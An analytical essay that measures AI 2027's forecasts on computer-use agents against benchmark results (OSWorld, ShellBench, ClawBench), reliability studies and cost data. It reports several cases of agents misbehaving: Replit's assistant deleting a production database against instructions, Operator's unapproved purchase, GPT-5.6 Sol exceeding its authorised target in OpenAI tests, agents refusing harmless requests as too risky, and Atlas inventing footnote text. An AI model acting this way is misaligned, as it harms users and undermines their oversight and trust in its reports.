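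By August 2026, when Yutori last updated the list, the best agents were probably near the highest possible score. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously faulty, some because the stored answer is wrong. However, 90% is not a strict limit, because the maintainers have kept making repairs and an agent can pass some faulty tasks by luck. Even so, the difference between 86% and 90% is probably weak evidence of a difference in skill.

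XLANG Lab released a harder successor in June 2026 and reports that OpenAI and Meta used it to evaluate their new models. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the new benchmark has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of its roughly 27 checkpoints, and even the strongest models score low.

### Whether the two versions are comparable

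AI 2027 named the original OSWorld test because the corrected version did not exist yet. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of repairs by a team of roughly ten people, covering some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block visitors that looked like bots. Some scoring scripts rejected correct work. For example, one task asked the agent to double-space two paragraphs, and there was more than one reasonable way to treat the empty line between them. The team mostly changed the scripts rather than the instructions, to preserve continuity with earlier scores.

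Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% on the original OSWorld to 36% on the corrected version, while Operator's fell from 38% to 31%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treats the two versions as interchangeable because neither looks clearly easier and humans score about 70% on both. On that basis, it concludes that the forecast was late "by weeks, not months".

Critics in the comments thought that the post was measuring the forecast against a different test. One estimated that the best score on the original version in early October was about 55.6%, far short of the forecast 65%. The commenter took the 63.4% that GTA1, a scaffold, scored with GPT-5 on the later version and subtracted the 7.8 points that Claude 3.7 had gained between versions. Using Operator's change instead gives about 70% on the original. The commenter later looked at GTA1's own results on both versions and withdrew the claim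 that progress was obviously slower.

The critics were right about the human figure. XLANG Lab carried over the 72% from its 2024 study without testing people again. Faulty scripts may have wrongly failed some of the students too, in which case people would score higher on the corrected version. An agent that scores 74% on that version has therefore beaten the published human figure but may still be worse than the students.

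Claude's rise and Operator's fall are both imperfect measures of how the difficulty changed. XLANG Lab had to write its own scaffolds for both models because the companies had not published everything about theirs. Operator's 38% came from OpenAI's setup and its 31% from XLANG Lab's, so the fall may have more to do with the scaffold than with the tasks. Operator was also allowed up to 200 steps per task in the original result and at most 100 in the new one, but this probably made little difference, since its score was no better with 100 steps than with 50.

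The corrected version seems somewhat easier for an agent of the same skill, because many of the repairs made scripts accept correct answers that they had previously rejected. A participant in a betting market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, noted that OpenAI had reported 42.9% for an updated Operator but believed that faults in the automatic scoring had lowered the figure. In the same discussion, another participant told Lifland, of the AI 2027 team, that perhaps nobody would bother to run the old version any more. Few people seem to have run it, so there is no direct way to check the forecast against the version it was about.

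A rough upper limit on the delay can still be estimated. If every agent gained as much from the repairs as Claude 3.7 did, 65% on the original would equal about 73% on the corrected version, and 80% would equal about 88%. Agents making a single attempt passed these marks on 25 February and 25 July 2026. This conversion is harsh on the forecasts, especially at high scores, where an agent has fewer failures left for repairs to fix. Even so, it puts the first forecast about six months late and the second about three. Those delays are longer than a matter of weeks, but they don't mean that agents failed to improve.

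The original test might have become useless if nobody had repaired it. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* expected scores to stall at around 70%, because the scripts assumed that websites would never change. However, Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab had changed about another 10% of the instructions after releasing the corrected version in July 2025, so even two scores on that version may come from slightly different tests.

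### Whether the best of ten attempts counts

Simular's Agent S3 scored 69.9% by running every task ten times and choosing which run to submit. A single run averaged 62.6%, so the extra attempts added about seven points. Manifold excluded scores obtained by automatically picking the best of several attempts, because the human testers apparently had only one try and could not see the scoring script. People would probably also have done better with several tries.

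*Checking in on AI-2027* counted the result. Its author argued in the comments that benchmarks like this measure what a system can do, whatever it costs to run. That is fair when the question is about the limits of the technology. It also suits some real work, since an agent editing a spreadsheet can make ten copies and keep the best one.

Choosing the best of several attempts suits the personal assistants in the forecast less well. An agent asked to order a burrito cannot place ten orders and keep only the best one. This problem does not show up in OSWorld because the virtual machine returns to its saved state after each attempt. For errands that involve other people or money, the single-attempt score is the better guide, and 11 December is the fairer date for the 65% score on the corrected version.

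### What the score leaves out

OSWorld gives an agent the same score whether it finishes a six-step task in six steps or 100. Xie and colleagues originally set the limit at 15 steps, which they thought was enough for most tasks, but the leading results on the verified list use 100. On Yutori's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58% with 50 and 63% with 100. Much of its success therefore came from having enough steps to recover from mistakes. If each step took five seconds, a 100-step run would last more than eight minutes, compared with the students' median of about two.

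A high score also doesn't necessarily reflect skill with a mouse. Epoch AI estimated that agents can complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and that for another 30% they can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. Its reviewers watched Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet software for programmers so that it could fill in a table without clicking through the cells. This is a sensible way to do office work, but an agent ordering for a customer on a food delivery site has no such shortcut.

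Only about 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites. Where these sites blocked automated visitors, XLANG Lab routed traffic through other addresses or switched to a different site, such as Ticketek in place of the ticket seller SeatGeek. These changes make the test of skill fairer, but they remove an obstacle that personal agents face on real shopping sites.

The test's scripts check whether the agent completed the task but, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, do little to check for unnecessary harmful actions along the way. An agent that deleted an unrelated folder while removing the subtitles could still pass. All failures also count the same, whether the agent did nothing or overwrote the user's only copy of a file.

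Finally, an agent taking the test cannot ask what an unclear request means. Two reviewers at Epoch AI disagreed about whether a request to "align the first textbox" on a slide was too ambiguous to carry out, since it could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. A good human assistant would ask, but the agent has to guess, and it fails if its guess is reasonable but differs from the stored answer. OSWorld scores therefore don't measure whether an agent knows when to check with its user.

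## Reliability: how often agents finish a task correctly

*AI 2027* described mid-2025 agents as "impressive in theory" and in hand-picked examples, but "in practice unreliable". "Unreliable" can mean several different faults, and OSWorld measures only one of them.

An agent's success rate, which OSWorld reports, is the share of attempted tasks it completes correctly. Its consistency is how often it gets the same result when it repeats a task. The severity of its failures is how much damage they cause, which can range from an empty shopping basket to groceries paid for and sent to an old address.

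Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose each completes six of ten weekly errands on average. One always completes the same six, so its owner can delegate those and do the other four. The other has a 60% chance of completing each errand, so its owner has to check all ten every week.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The agent that always completes the same six errands therefore scores 1, and the one with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. They also test robustness (whether an agent still succeeds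 when someone rewords the request or a tool breaks down) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results).

### How errors add up over many steps

Marcus complains that each additional step is another chance to go wrong. If a task needs N steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, it gets them all right with probability p^N. A 20-step task therefore succeeds 36% of the time if p is 95%, and 82% of the time if p is 99%.

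| Steps in the task | 95% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

A food order of a few dozen clicks falls between the second and third rows. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% a step more than doubles the success rate at 20 steps, so a modest gain in accuracy can turn a useless product into a useful one. The same arithmetic makes high reliability hard to achieve, because an agent would have to get about 99.95% of its steps right to complete 99% of 20-step tasks.

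The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their errors, because it counts the task as failed after one wrong click. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses it only as a baseline for this reason. The estimate can also be too high or too low because errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong, and one that has understood a website may get a long series of steps right.

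Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents correct their own mistakes in 1,259 recorded runs on OSWorld-Verified and a set of web tasks. Two language models labeled the mistakes and whether the agent later fixed them, and three researchers checked the labels. The agents fixed 725 of their 1,403 mistakes (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent on Delta Air Lines' website typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form. It detected the error at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the site and continued the task.

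An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time if it fixes none of its errors. If it fixes half of them, only 2.5% of its steps stay wrong, and it completes the task about 60% of the time. Agents fixed 55% of their mistakes on the desktop tasks but only 33% on the web tasks. Different models ran the two sets, so the gap may come from the models, the tasks or both.

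Agents are much worse at repairing a mistake that they have already built on. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use agents took over their own failed runs at various points after the original mistake, with no warning that anything was wrong. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully repaired the damage in at most 7.7% of cases. Even agents that recognised the error usually left it in place or fixed only some of its effects. All these runs had already ended in failure, so the sample leaves out the slips that agents catch at once, and the 7.7% does not contradict the 52%. Similarly, most agents in the simulated survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026) eventually recovered from explicit error messages, but they skipped preparations and lost track of details when no message prompted them.

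The simple formula therefore describes some tasks much better than others. Across the 10,664 runs in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, as the formula predicts. It fell fastest on a task in which one wrong edit spoiled everything after it. For the strongest models, it fell most slowly on a task where this did not happen. In shopping, a wrong item in the basket does not affect the other items, but a wrong delivery address affects the whole order.

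Toby Ord applied the same idea to minutes instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. In the data Ord used, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were only a quarter to a sixth as long as those they completed half the time. For the same agent, that would be 10 to 15 minutes.

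Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the curves cannot show this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain, so the average risk appears to fall even if the risk within each task is constant. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the risk within a task really falls, users have reason to trust an agent that has started well more as it goes on.

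### When a fallible agent still saves time

An agent that often fails can still be worth using if its user can check the result quickly. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c minutes. The user always checks the work and does the task by hand if the agent failed, so the average time is c + (1 − p)t minutes. The agent therefore saves time on average when c is less than pt.

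If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on a ten-minute task and the user redoes the failures by hand, the agent saves time only when checking its work takes under seven minutes. If checking takes two minutes, the user spends five minutes on average, half the original time. Time spent explaining the task and approving actions counts as checking time too, so every confirmation step makes the agent save a little less time.

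The rule applies when a failed task only has to be redone. If a failure also takes d minutes to clean up, checking must take less than pt − (1 − p)d. With ten minutes of cleanup, the limit in the example falls from seven minutes to four. With 30 minutes, it falls below zero, and the agent wastes time even if checking is instant. An agent with a 70% success rate can therefore save or waste time, depending on how long its failures take to clean up.

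The rule also depends on a check catching every error. This is nearly true when a program can test the answer, but a person reading a neat summary of 40 emails may not notice that the agent left one out. Agents help most with work that is slow to do, quick to check and easy to undo. A weekly grocery order doesn't fit well, because a practised shopper is fast and checking the basket means rereading the whole list.

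Anthropic has tried to reduce the checking that users do. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, its browser agent can now act without asking for approval each time, because a separate model first checks that each action is safe and matches the request. This should save users many interruptions, but it probably would not catch an omission, since every click in an order can be reasonable while three items are still missing from the basket.

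### Errands and office work in 2025

In June 2025, the journalist Timothy Lee gave OpenAI's Operator a shopping list with 16 items ticked (Lee 2025, *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*). OpenAI's launch video had used a handwritten list of five. Operator included several items without ticks, misread "(5)" beside the bananas as 15, and omitted the Cheerios. After Lee corrected these mistakes, it found the right shop but put only 13 of the 16 items in the basket, leaving out the pineapple, the onions and the pasta sauce.

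A second attempt went worse. The shop's website logged Operator out partway through, and after Lee logged it back in, Operator wrongly reported that some items were unavailable for delivery. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee ordered the same items by hand in less than four minutes. Even a perfect agent would save time only if Lee spent less time than that on instructions and checking. The two other agents Lee tried did worse than Operator.

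The length of the list probably explains part of the difference from the demonstration. An agent that gets each item right 81% of the time, as Operator did on its first attempt, would fill a five-item basket perfectly about 35% of the time and a 16-item basket less than 4% of the time. This is a rough calculation from one shopping trip, but it shows how a demonstration of a short task can mislead even if nothing is faked.

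Agents had even more trouble with office work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 175 tasks in a simulated software company with its own websites for code, documents, project management and chat. The tasks covered areas such as programming, project management and finance. Some required the agent to message colleagues, simulated by another language model, for information missing from the instructions. Each task had several checkpoints, and an agent had to pass all of them to complete the task.

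The best model in the later results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. It scored 39.3% when Xu and colleagues gave partial credit, with half of each task's score for checkpoints and half for finishing. These scores imply that the agent earned about a quarter of the checkpoint points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses. Xu and colleagues warn against applying the result to whole jobs, because they chose concrete tasks with clear goals and did not try to cover all the work in these occupations.

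In 2025, agents' success depended heavily on how demanding the task was. *From Simple to Impossible How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants*, published by the Technology Policy Institute in November 2025, reports that agents succeeded on 52% of simple, well-specified research tasks but never when asked for all the available data files. Requests for "all" of something are difficult because, as with Lee's list, missing a single item means failure.

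Users had reason to be wary. TidBITS's *Can Agentic Web Browsers Count?* describes three jobs that a reviewer had given to ChatGPT Atlas: filling an Amazon basket, sending an email and preparing a restaurant booking. Its writer says the thought of handing over any of them "fills me with horror". Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking answers, was the most frequently mentioned concern about AI in general.

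*AI 2027* was right that agents would be unreliable in practice in 2025. They failed most office tasks and some errands that take a person a few minutes. The scenario's description of agents as "impressive in theory" is harder to judge because it set no standard. It probably meant results like those on OSWorld, where agents looked nearly ready, scoring around 60% against 72% for the students.

### Errands on live websites in 2026

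In an early test in 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tried to hand over part of their job to AI. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes three tasks, one of which was moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This normally takes the writer about two hours, most of it tedious copying and formatting.

Anthropic's browser agent struggled even to copy the article's text. It first tried to download the document and reported that no window had opened, although the writer could see one. Later it scrolled down the page and read the article from screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text to Substack correctly, but it left out some footnotes, made up the text of those it added, and did not use Substack's footnote feature.

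At one point Atlas moved the cursor over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers, but it did not click, and the writer stepped in. The trial involved one person and lasted an hour at most, so it can't provide a success rate. It does show that checking is hard, because invented footnotes look much like real ones. In February, the writer gave agents a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

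A larger test on live websites found the same gap between benchmark scores and real errands. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 everyday tasks on 144 working websites, such as buying things, making appointments and applying for jobs. People had completed every task first. When agents tried the tasks, a browser extension blocked only the final request before it reached the website, so the test could check the details of an order without placing it.

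Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Some failures came from poor reasoning, but others occurred because websites blocked agents as bots, or because agents refused harmless requests as too risky or stopped just before the final action. Only a better model would fix errors such as misread forms, but websites could quickly end the blocking by choosing to admit agents.

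Figures like these go out of date quickly. Giacomo Zecchini of the web consultancy Merj, who began studying browser agents in November 2025, warns in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (2026) that agents may now pass a scenario they failed in December, and that a new model may fail in a new way. ClawBench dates from April, and much stronger models have come out since.

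Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, published a broader but weaker comparison at the end of August. It gave 45 browsing agents up to two points for each of ten abilities. None got all 20 points, as TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reported. The average for completing purchases was only 0.43 out of two, and agents often reached the checkout but could not finish. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, Decodo first scored how clearly each company documented an ability and then tested selected claims. Claude for Chrome and Amazon's Nova Act each scored 18 out of 20, but this does not mean they completed 90% of tasks.

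Some advertised abilities failed when tested. According to an article in The Next Web, one agent's promotional demonstration showed it fixing bugs in files that did not exist in the code. When testers gave it ten real tasks, it completed two. Agents also struggled with office work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents could finish only about a quarter of the work tasks in a new benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. That is no higher than the 30% on TheAgentCompany, but the tasks are different, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress or decline.

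### The same task, several times

A single test run cannot show whether an agent would complete the same task correctly again. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 research and file-handling questions from the GAIA test and 26 customer service cases, such as refunds and changed bookings, from τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench cases because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them.

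Across two years of releases, the models' success rates rose much faster than their reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service cases and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that a more capable model can find several routes to an answer and does not always choose the same one.

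Agents coped fairly well when the testers made a fifth of the tool calls fail. Many did worse when the testers reworded the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success. On GAIA, though, they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, which a user would need to know to check only the doubtful ones. The study covers two tests with one scaffold each, and other scaffolds might give different results.

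The newest evidence is more favourable to agents. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 everyday tasks based on more than ten million real requests to AI assistants. The tasks include realistic clutter, with 188 files in a typical task, some of them out of date or contradictory. Agents work through typed commands and direct connections instead of the screen. Each combination of model, scaffold and effort setting had three attempts at each task. Several of the testers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds compared, but the choice of scaffold made little difference to the scores.

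OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of single attempts. Over three attempts, it passed 48.8% of the tasks every time, 26.3% once or twice, and 24.9% never. If its chance had been 62.5% on every task, it would have passed only 24% of them every time and failed 5% every time, so its results depended more on the task than on luck. Its consistency is about 0.77 by the Princeton formula, which is slightly too high because three attempts can miss an occasional failure.

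The 26% of tasks that the agent passed only some of the time are a problem for users, because one good result doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed at the same task next week. Running several attempts and choosing the best would help with these tasks but not with the 25% that the agent never passed.

ShellBench's grading is also strict, so 62.5% understates how often the agents were useful. One task requires agents to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that determined the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. Another 331 failed solely for not naming the files, though most of those answers would have satisfied a user who only wanted a restaurant. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the leading models in the test, did most of the grading, and it agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample of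 individual criteria.

### How much damage failures do

In the best-known failure of 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, whose product writes and runs software for its users, deleted a company's production database (the live copy of its data) despite instructions not to. Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs did far less harm, but both agents broke a limit that only worked if the model obeyed it.

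Asking for approval before any irreversible action protects against failures like Replit's deleted database, which are obvious at once but may be hard to undo. It does little about errors like the invented footnotes, which are easy to correct but may go unnoticed for months.

ShellBench separates mistakes in the work from harmful or forbidden steps. Over all 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.4% of runs and Gemini 4 Carbon in 20.6%, although Gemini had the fourth-highest success rate. About one in ten of the attempts that did everything correctly still broke a safety rule. One task, for example, required the agent to use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment without revealing the entry in its reply.

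Some of these failures could cost a business money. In a task about checking freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Others are milder than the label suggests. The safety criterion that agents failed most often in the public tasks requires a plan for a child's school pickup, and an agent fails it by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they count broken rules and do not measure harm, so the 9.4% probably overestimates dangerous behaviour.

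Other evidence suggests that severe failures are becoming rarer. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke far fewer rules in customer service cases, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. OpenAI tested its models on difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards of the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the tests. A result of zero in one company's test doesn't rule out rare failures, which matter a great deal when millions of people use a product.

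Of the 35 agents in Decodo's comparison that claimed to handle multi-step tasks, 51% did not document asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. Only two, Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop, documented that they can complete a purchase and that they pause for the user first. Some of the others may pause without documenting it, but buyers can't tell in advance.

In late 2026, "in practice unreliable" still fairly describes an agent that works alone on an unfamiliar errand, but it no longer fits agents that do familiar tasks under a quick check. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on ShellBench is 62.5%, so a user saves time on an average task if checking takes less than about five-eighths of the time needed to do it by hand. On the half of the tasks that it always passed, checking can take longer and still save time. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the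 time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision. Companies have meanwhile moved towards unsupervised agents such as Muse and Dots, which need to be considerably more reliable than Operator to deserve the same trust.

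## What agents cost

AI 2027 forecast that the best agent performance in mid-2025 would cost "hundreds of dollars a month". That is a subscription price, which limits who can buy an agent. A business that runs thousands of tasks cares more about the cost per attempt, which is the price of the computing used in one run, whether or not it succeeds. The cost per finished task is higher because it includes the cost of failed runs.

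### The cost of a finished task

Companies that build on a model usually pay by the token. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, costs $3 for every million tokens it reads and $15 for every million it writes, according to a Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison posted. At those prices, an agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $4.50 per attempt. Agents read a lot because the scaffold resends the record of earlier steps to the model at each new step.

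If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per finished task is c/p. An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.00 per finished task. One that costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time costs $0.84 per finished task, so it is cheaper overall despite its higher price per attempt.

This formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt failed. If a person spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the first agent costs $3.00 per finished task and the second costs $1.89. The formula also doesn't apply to tasks that an agent always fails.

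Published costs are usually per attempt. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculates its "cost per task" by dividing the total cost of running its tests by the number of tasks, including those the model got wrong. This makes cheap models that fail often look like better value than they are.

### Subscriptions and limits

The two prices in the scenario's footnote were only a few months old. In December 2024, OpenAI launched the $200 Pro plan at ten times the price of its previous premium plan, and Cognition began selling Devin to the public for $500 a month. A month later, The Information reported that Altman had said OpenAI was losing money on Pro.

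Cheaper plans soon followed. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, Cognition began selling Devin from $20 a month and charging for its work by the unit. ChatGPT agent launched in July on both the $20 Plus plan and the $200 Pro plan. Pro subscribers got the same agent with ten times as many requests a month, so a subscriber who used every request and valued nothing else in the subscription paid $0.50 per request on either plan.

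In other cases a higher price did buy better results. Pro subscribers also got o3-pro, a version of OpenAI's o3 model that uses far more computing on each question. The review *o3 Turns Pro* found its answers definitely better than o3's, but so slow that they were often not worth the wait. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) called the scenario's passage on unreliable and expensive agents "broadly accurate". That seems fair for mid-2025, though the high price often paid for heavy use rather than a more skilful agent.

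ChatGPT's top price had not changed by March 2026. Ardalis' *AI Benefits* (2026) lists ChatGPT plans at $8, $20 and $200 a month, and Anthropic's Claude Max at $100 to $200. Claude Max was popular with developers who let coding agents work on their own. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, cost $10 or $39 a month. Its free plan allowed 2,000 code completions a month but only 50 agent requests.

By November 2026, the most expensive plan did not always include a better model than cheaper plans. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon only in its top plan, Ultra, but offered Neon in both Ultra and the cheaper Pro plan. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index and Carbon scored 60.

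Flat subscriptions are a poor fit for agents because one subscriber may ask a few questions a week while another leaves an agent running all day. A hard coding task costs $15.47 per attempt with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), so $200 would pay for about 13 attempts. Companies can limit their losses by capping requests, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, or by charging for usage, as Cognition did with Devin. Users can save money by doing their heavy work on a flat plan. *o3 Turns Pro* judged o3-pro prohibitively expensive to use at scale when paying by the token, and recommended running several queries at once in the chat interface instead.

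### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

According to the footnote on prices, the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive, while the price of any fixed level of ability falls about 50-fold a year. Both can be true if buyers keep moving to better models.

The figure of 50 comes from Epoch AI, which chose a test score and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match it over time. GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions for $0.12. The line Epoch AI fitted to such points falls 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, so 50 summarizes a wide range. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue.

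These prices are per token, and cheaper tokens do not always make a task cheaper, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models with the best combinations of price and score. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

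Their evidence on software is weaker. It comes from SWE-bench Verified, the closest of their tests to what agents do. The average fall looked similar, but they had only 19 models, and the uncertainty range included no fall at all.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The price of a fixed level of ability probably falls faster, because the models sold in each tier also improve. The table converts each estimate into the time a price takes to fall tenfold.

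| Estimate | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote in AI 2027 | 50-fold | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on science questions | 40-fold | 7 to 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest-scoring models | 31-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main estimate | 5-fold to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | 3.7 years |
| Du, mid-tier models | 1.6-fold | 5.1 years |

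The best general estimate is that the cost of a whole task falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, so the footnote's 50-fold was probably too high. Part of the saving comes from models that need fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), relaying an Epoch AI comparison, describes two OpenAI models that each scored about 27% on the same mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used 5 million. The cost would have fallen by less than the token count if GPT-5.2's price per token was higher.

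The footnote's other claim, that the most advanced systems would get more expensive, has held up better. Holmes, in *Why Replit is Betting AI Prices Will Never Come Down*, reported that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had barely become cheaper in a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test on a typical new model stayed flat or rose, because new models were larger and reasoned for longer. In 2026, the leading companies raised token prices even on some models sold as fast and economical. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run through Artificial Analysis's tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to Google's more expensive line.

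### Whether the best agents cost more than people

In December 2025, Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compared agents' costs with wages. Ord used a chart from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The chart plots the length of task each model can complete with a 50% success rate against the money spent on it. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so Ord could express an agent's cost per hour of human work. On the same chart, a software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

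At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40. Costs rose steeply as models approached the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. These rates are per attempt, and the agent failed half the time, so each finished task cost twice as much. A finished 45-minute task cost about $20 with GPT-5 and $90 with an engineer, while a finished two-hour task cost $480 with GPT-5 and $240 with an engineer.

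The figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR appears to have estimated them from the price of an older model, o1. The method may also overstate typical costs. A model needs a large budget to reach a two-hour limit partly because that budget must cover its longest runs, and an ordinary two-hour task may use much less.

Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising at the frontier, and concluded that practical use of agents would therefore lag further and further behind what they could do in tests. Falling prices for a fixed ability limit this lag. A price that falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year halves in about four to five months, so GPT-5's two-hour task would soon cost no more than the engineer even if Ord's figures were right. The lag would keep growing only if each new gain in ability started at a much higher multiple of human wages than the one before.

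### The model ten times cheaper

The AI Futures Project forecast that Agent-1-mini would come out about eight months after Agent-1 at a tenth of the price, which is equivalent to prices falling about 31-fold a year. That matches the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest-scoring models, but their main estimate implies only a three- to fivefold fall over eight months.

Gemini 4 Neon is one candidate for a real-world counterpart to Agent-1-mini. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as offering "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. On Artificial Analysis's coding tasks, Neon cost $6.86 per attempt, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. All three scored 58 or 59, so Neon was also cheaper per finished task, but only by a factor of about two. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, which may explain some of the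 cost difference.

Prices had fallen by a similar amount earlier in the year. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5 on its general index, at $1.04 per task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored within three points of Fable 5 and cost $0.94 per task. Buyers could therefore get nearly the best performance for between a third and a half of the highest price, though not for a tenth of it.

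Larger savings meant accepting a weaker model. An Artificial Analysis talk, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, put the leading coding agents at more than $4 per task and the coding tool Cursor, running its own Composer 2.5 model, at under 50 cents. In a chart that Willison described, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 50 on the general index at about $0.028 per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. In June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 56.

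Whether the forecast came true depends on how much weaker than Agent-1 its cheaper version was supposed to be. If a gap of ten points is acceptable, a model far more than ten times cheaper existed months before the deadline, since V4 Flash cost about a hundredth as much per task as Fable 5. But V4 Flash came from a Chinese competitor, and in the scenario the leading American company releases the cheaper model. With less than a month to go, no model has yet matched the best of early 2026 at a tenth of the price.

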